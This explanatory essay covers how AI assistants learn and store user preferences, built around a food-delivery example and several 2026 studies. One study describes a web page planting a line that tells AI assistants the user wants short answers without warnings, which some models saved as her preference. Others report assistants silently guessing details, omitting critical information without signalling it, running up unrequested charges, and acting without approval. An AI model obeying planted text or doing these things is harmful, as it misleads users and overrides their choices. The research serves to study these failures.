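If an assistant has a record of which delivery app its user prefers, it doesn't have to ask her. *Preference elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking them, observing their choices or offering them examples. The assistant can then store the result as a *standing preference*, a setting, rule or memory that determines later choices of the same kind. For our pizza buyer, this might be the note "orders food on DoorDash".

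The assistant could base its note of what the user prefers on a setting, a written instruction, her past choices or her answer to a question, any of which can mislead it.

| Source | What the assistant learns | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | She chose DoorDash as her food app during setup | She didn't have Uber Eats at the time |
| Written instruction | "Always use the cheapest app" | She wasn't thinking of a night when the cheapest pizza takes 90 minutes |
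| Past choices | She placed 18 of her last 20 orders on DoorDash | DoorDash was giving her a discount, which has expired |
| Answer to a question | She said "Uber Eats" last Friday | A friend had given her a voucher for that one order |

Ordinary software can enforce a setting without interpreting anything, but the setting covers only what the assistant's maker thought to include. For example, a menu of food apps doesn't let the user specify "Uber Eats, unless DoorDash is a lot cheaper". The user can put that in a written instruction, but the assistant then has to work out what "a lot" means.

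Past choices take no effort to collect, but an order history usually leaves out the user's reasons. For example, if a user has ordered through DoorDash 18 times, an assistant that has only the dates and app names will infer that she likes DoorDash. If it can also read her receipts, it may find that all 18 orders were discounted and that the discount has since ended.

The sources can also disagree. If her setting is DoorDash but she placed her last ten orders by hand on Uber Eats, the setting is probably out of date, and the assistant has a good reason to ask.

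### Describing a preference or showing it

People may find it easier to make a choice than to explain how they make it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this with 267 people online. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, such as a certain payment and a larger one they might not receive. Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, while they could still see their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries.

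The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's prompt, then had both predict the participant's later choices. The copy with the choices was right 74 percent of the time and the copy with the prompt 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two past choices were enough for Claude to predict as accurately as it did from the prompt.

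That average gap is small, but the differences between individuals are larger. About half of the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices, a quarter did better with a prompt, and for the rest it made no difference. When participants had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance. Letting users decide whether an assistant learns from their history or their instructions therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions, though some will have other reasons to decide, such as privacy.

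Writing the prompt seems to be the difficult part. When an AI facing the same lotteries wrote the prompts instead, agents that followed them did about as well as agents given the choice data. This suggests that an assistant could draft a preference from the user's orders and ask her to correct it.

An order history is worse evidence of what a user prefers than the choices in this experiment. Ellis and Huang's agent could see the lottery that each participant had turned down, whereas a DoorDash receipt doesn't show what the same pizza cost on Uber Eats or whether the user looked. The later lotteries also closely resembled the earlier ones, whereas a discount that influenced an earlier order may have expired by the next one. But a preference for an app can be much easier to put into words than an attitude to risk, as in "I have Uber One, so use Uber Eats."

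The researchers got similar results with GPT-5.4, but when a person's prompt and past choices pointed to different lotteries, GPT-5.4 was less likely than Claude to follow the prompt. A user who moves her instructions to another assistant may find that it gives them less weight relative to her past choices.

### Phone agents that read the user's history

Several groups have tested whether phone agents can work out preferences like these from records of the user's past actions. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to our example. It runs on a simulated Android phone with two food delivery apps. In one task, the user says "order lunch for me today", and the agent has to choose the app, the food, the budget and the payment method.

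The agent gets a log of the user's earlier actions, with times and places, mixed with irrelevant entries. It doesn't get the user's profile, but it can question a simulated user who has it. The four invented users are a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother.

Chen and colleagues tested 11 models, and even strong ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded less than half the time when the request was vague. The models could operate the apps well enough, but in 93.8 percent of Claude's failures on the personalised tasks, it had handled the clarification badly or satisfied only some of the user's preferences.

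Some details of an order aren't in any log. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, separated what an agent can infer from what it has to ask. Their simulated iPhone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, with 3,051 recorded events across 26 apps. For the request "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant Jordan means. Only Jordan, played by a language model, knows the time and the size of the party. The benchmark has 130 tasks, and these are the results for four of the seven agents:

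| Agent | Carried out the required steps | Got inferable details right | Got details only the user knew right | Asked for the details only the user knew | Got the whole task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |

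The agents were fairly good at reading the history but much worse at recognising which details were missing from it. Kimi K3 asked for 16 percent of the details that only Jordan knew but got 39 percent of them right, so it probably guessed some correctly. Users have little reason to suspect that an assistant is guessing if it guesses right a few times.

The questions weren't always useful either. Across the seven agents, between 23 and 40 percent of questions were repetitive, irrelevant, or about something already in the history. When Ning and colleagues added a separate step for clarification, the agents asked more of the necessary questions and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was needless.

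In 34 of the tasks, the obvious reading of the history is wrong or no longer enough, because Jordan explicitly asks for something unusual, has recently changed habits, or can't have the usual option. For example, if most of the flights in the history have window seats but all the recent ones have aisle seats, an agent that counts past choices would wrongly book a window seat.

Real histories are probably harder to interpret than Jordan's, because human reviewers revised the data wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, until it supported a clear answer. A real user might order from DoorDash at home and Uber Eats at work, and sometimes let a flatmate use her phone.

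An assistant also has to decide how much repetition justifies an inference. *PersonalAlign* (2026) distinguishes one-off requests, preferences and routines. A one-off request needs full instructions, while a preference has come up often enough that a short request will do. A routine has recurred so often in nearly the same form that the assistant can infer it from the time and situation alone. By this standard, ordering the same pizza on twelve Fridays would be a routine. But if those orders depended on a half-price Friday offer from DoorDash, it would be a mistake to continue them at full price.

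### Preferences the user doesn't have yet

So far, the user has had a preference for the assistant to find. Sometimes she doesn't have one, because she has never thought about the matter or lacks the facts to decide. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that agents should then help people form preferences instead of only asking about them. They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature:

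- A *search feature* is one the user already has a view on, such as price, so a question is enough.
- An *experience feature* is one she can judge only from examples. She may not know how thin she likes a crust until she sees a few pizzas.
- A *credence feature* needs an explanation. She can't say whether she minds a delivery app's commission until someone tells her that restaurants pay one.

The researchers tested this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline and the material, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant wanted help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. Those figures count any written answer, so they don't show that the preferences would last or lead to a better purchase.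 People also needed help with different features, so a fixed list of questions wouldn't suit everyone.

When an assistant asks "DoorDash or Uber Eats?", a user who doesn't know how the two apps compare that night may just name the one she remembers best. If the assistant stores that answer, it will treat her guess as a preference for months.

Saracay and colleagues also built a shopping test called CoShop. Its simulated customers know only a few of their own preferences at first and form more when an agent gives them examples or explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had every preference from the start. Its five-turn conversations with these customers led to the right item 27.6 percent of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56 percent in clothes, films or books. The simulated customers follow the researchers' theory exactly, so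 the test shows how agents would do if the theory is right. It also assumes that each customer has one right item, which is rarely true of someone ordering a pizza.

Preferences can also change while an agent works. *ACCORD* (2026) tests four situations in online shopping and travel booking, and all of them can occur in one pizza order:

- The user hasn't mentioned a firm requirement, such as no mushrooms.
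- She would like a thin crust but would accept a regular one.
- She wants her favourite pizzeria, which is closed, and needs to settle on another.
- She hadn't considered collecting the pizza until the assistant mentioned that it would save $8.

The best of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of the user's preferences less than 30 percent of the time. The models had the most trouble with requests that couldn't be met and with preferences that arose along the way. Telling them to reason before each step about what they didn't know made no real difference. Newer models may well do better, but even a better model would have to mention collection before the user could want it.

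These results also show that a short memory note can leave out how strong a preference is. "Likes thin crust" doesn't record whether the user would refuse anything else, and "uses DoorDash" doesn't record whether she would switch to save $5. An assistant that treats both notes as firm rules may pass over a pizza she would have been happy with.

One cautious response is to stop the assistant from filling such gaps itself. *MAESTRO* (2026) describes an assistant that helps people through an app's screens. Under its instructions, if the user's criteria narrow the options but she hasn't picked one, the assistant should suggest an option without committing her to it. It also shouldn't assume an unstated tie-breaker, such as the cheapest or nearest option. If both apps offered a pizza under $35, it would have to show her both options. This protects her choice of app, but it can be too strict. If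 the same pizza would arrive at the same time from both apps and one charged $5 less, nearly everyone would want the assistant to take the cheaper one.

### How a standing preference becomes a silent default

Suppose a user says in March, "Use DoorDash tonight, I've got a voucher." The assistant orders the pizza and saves a note that she prefers DoorDash. In June she says, "Order me a pizza," and the assistant opens DoorDash without mentioning Uber Eats. It is following the preference it recorded, but her instruction was only for that one evening, and she may not know the note exists. The note has become a default that will be hard for her to discover, because an assistant that treats it as her preference has no reason to ask which app she wants.

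Stored preferences can also affect unrelated choices. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) asked five models 100 everyday questions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the user. Twenty questions, such as whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, depended on the user's priorities, so a good answer would lay out the considerations on each side.

When the models' memory held only the facts of the situation, they picked an option without explaining the trade-off in at most 3 percent of answers. Cahyono then added the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to the memory. In another version, the user had earlier asked the model to summarise a web page containing a line that told AI assistants she wanted very short answers without warnings. The model then wrote its own memory notes. The table shows how often each model then picked an option without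 explaining the trade-off.

| Model | With a stored preference for short answers | After a web page tried to plant a preference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 80% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 0% |

A stylistic preference for short answers led four of the five models to choose the user's transport more often, although she hadn't asked them to. The same could plausibly happen with food. A user who once told her assistant to keep things brief might stop hearing about Uber Eats because naming a second app makes the answer longer.

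DeepSeek and Gemini saved the planted line as the user's own preference every time, while Claude Haiku never did. The line was about brevity, but a restaurant could presumably try to plant "prefers DoorDash" through its page in the same way. If that worked, it would keep steering the assistant's choices after the user had left the page.

Models also treated passing remarks as general traits. In an unrelated chat, such as one about a parking form, the user said that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers. Four models recorded this in at least 99 percent of the conversations, and Claude Haiku did so in 78 percent. Most of the models then left important information out of later answers more often, although part of the increase seemed to come from having had any earlier chat.

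When the preference for short answers was stored in memory, the share of Gemini's answers that lacked something critical rose from 16 to 64 percent. Across the five models, 78 to 96 percent of the answers with such a gap contained no sign of it, so users would rarely notice what was missing.

Cahyono tested two remedies in a harder case, where the memory described an anxious user who wanted brevity and she also asked the model to keep it simple. An instruction never to leave out important information, and to admit any omissions, mostly led models to admit omissions rather than avoid them. The share of Gemini's answers with unadmitted omissions fell from 54 to 5 percent, but 58 percent of its answers still lacked something critical, down from 68 percent. Most models did better with a two-stage method, in which the model listed the essential points without seeing the user's profile, then adapted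 the answer to her. The two-stage method also cut the rate at which DeepSeek decided for the user from 60 to 15 percent, and Claude Haiku's from 40 percent to zero.

A food assistant could use the two-stage method by listing the apps that can deliver the pizza before it reads its stored information about her. It could then recommend DoorDash because of her past orders and keep Uber Eats on the list.

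The experiment tested answers to questions, not actions in apps, and each figure in the table rests on only 40 answers. Models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and the author was the only person who reviewed the questions. But only the memory changed between versions, so it is a good explanation for differences as large as DeepSeek's and Gemini's. The stored preference hardly changed GPT-6 Luna's answers, which suggests that memory doesn't have to have such a large effect.

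### Limits set in advance

A standing preference can also restrict the assistant without telling it what the user likes, as in "Never spend more than $35 on dinner" or "use only these two apps." The assistant can follow these limits without guessing the user's taste.

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people want to control when they hand work to an agent. They analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, the downloadable agent that made Jack Luo's dating profile. They used a language model to identify what each writer cared about, which of 18 parts of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. Writers were least often satisfied in posts about what the agent consumed and what it cost, where only 35.3 percent got what they wanted.

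Much of the anger was about spending nobody had asked for. One user found the agent running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether it had anything to do. Another had set an alert for heavy use, but an alert only reports money the agent has already spent, and the user still couldn't keep consumption down. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend a spending limit that the agent can't exceed.

These bills were for running the agent, but a ceiling on purchases makes sense for the same reason. The user might want a monthly ceiling as well as one for each order, because a limit on each order doesn't stop the assistant from placing ten orders. Neither ceiling helps her choose between paying $26 on Uber Eats and $31 on DoorDash.

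Ma and colleagues also recommend that agents start with narrow access and let users widen it. Many of the writers worried about what they had allowed the agent to reach, though usually not because it had done any harm. The researchers note that their data don't show that narrower access would have prevented an incident. Narrow access also limits an assistant's ability to compare apps. If it can open only DoorDash, it can't find a cheaper pizza on Uber Eats unless the user gives it more access.

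Finally, they recommend that an approval persist within the scope the user gave it. One user complained that a Mac Mini kept requesting permission for things they had just asked the agent to do. Another was content with a single lasting rule that nothing be sent out without a person's approval. If our user has approved DoorDash for dinner at home, the assistant shouldn't ask again every Friday, but the approval wouldn't cover a grocery order.

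Reddit posts overrepresent early adopters and people with complaints, and a few prolific users may have written many of them. They are better evidence of which controls some users want than of how many want them.

Many products already offer limits of this kind. In October 2026, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products from 18 companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Siri (*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*). For each type of control, they counted the products that had at least one, leaving out products where that type didn't apply.

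| What the user can do | Products |
|---|---|
| Limit which apps, sites, files or networks an agent can reach | 21 of 28 |
| Require approval before the agent acts | 19 of 28 |
| Turn off or limit memory | 18 of 28 |
| Pause or delete scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Turn off personalisation based on other data | 11 of 28 |
| Revoke an agent's access and clear its working state | 11 of 28 |

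A control is less useful if the user can't tell whether it is on. The documentation gave the default state for only 40 percent of the controls. For the rest, a user would have to find the setting to check.

The audit covered what companies say about their controls and did not test whether the controls work. It also covered only controls that stop or limit something, so it can't show how many products let a user name a preferred delivery app. A user who usually prefers DoorDash could use some of these controls to block Uber Eats entirely, but that is a poor substitute for stating her preference.

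Kochar and colleagues also built a small travel agent in which the user decides, for each type of action, whether the agent may go ahead or must ask. The task involved six actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket, sending passport details to an airline and signing up for a newsletter. Under the platform's defaults, the agent took four of the six without the user's approval. Under her preferences, it asked before doing anything she hadn't explicitly allowed, and it didn't act if she wasn't there to answer. A food assistant could use the same design, but its list of actions would need to include choosing the app. If the list had only "fill a cart" and "pay", an assistant with permission to fill a cart could also pick DoorDash without asking.

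### What a usable standing preference needs

A good note about our pizza buyer might read: "For dinner at home, use DoorDash while I have DashPass. If Uber Eats is more than $5 cheaper, show me both." Few people would write that themselves, but the assistant could draft it after she answers a question about which app to use, and she could accept or change it with a tap.

The note's *scope* is dinner at home, so it doesn't apply to office lunches or to buying groceries through DoorDash. It also records her reason and how much she cares, which "prefers DoorDash" leaves out. Scope also matters when products change. In another of Kochar and colleagues' prototypes, a productivity assistant gains two new tools six months after the user signed up, and the user's original consent doesn't cover them. Similarly, if our user installs a third delivery app, the assistant should check whether the note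 was meant to rule it out.

The user also needs to see a stored note when it affects her. She can check what the assistant has stored in a list in the settings menu, but she probably won't open it before ordering dinner. A line such as "Using DoorDash because you have DashPass" would reach her in time if it appeared before the assistant filled a cart. The list should also record where each note came from. She would treat "you told me this in March" differently from "I inferred this from your orders", and a note that came from a web page would stand out.

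A saved preference should expire. One based on a membership can end with the membership, and one based on a voucher can end the same night. If the assistant doesn't know the reason for a preference, it can ask again when something suggests a change, such as the user placing two orders by hand in a different app. Having every preference expire after a few weeks would be simpler, but it would bring back the repeated questions that saving the preference was supposed to prevent.

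Finally, the user must be able to correct the note easily. If she says "not DoorDash", the assistant should change tonight's order immediately and then find out whether she means only tonight. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the assistant can read the same 18 DoorDash orders and write it again. In the audit, 27 of the 30 products let users delete data, but far fewer let them turn off personalisation based on other data. One of the prototypes lets a user keep a visible archive of her conversations without the assistant recalling them later, or keep the transcripts without the assistant building a profile from them. A similar option would let our user keep her receipts and still have the assistant forget that she once preferred DoorDash.
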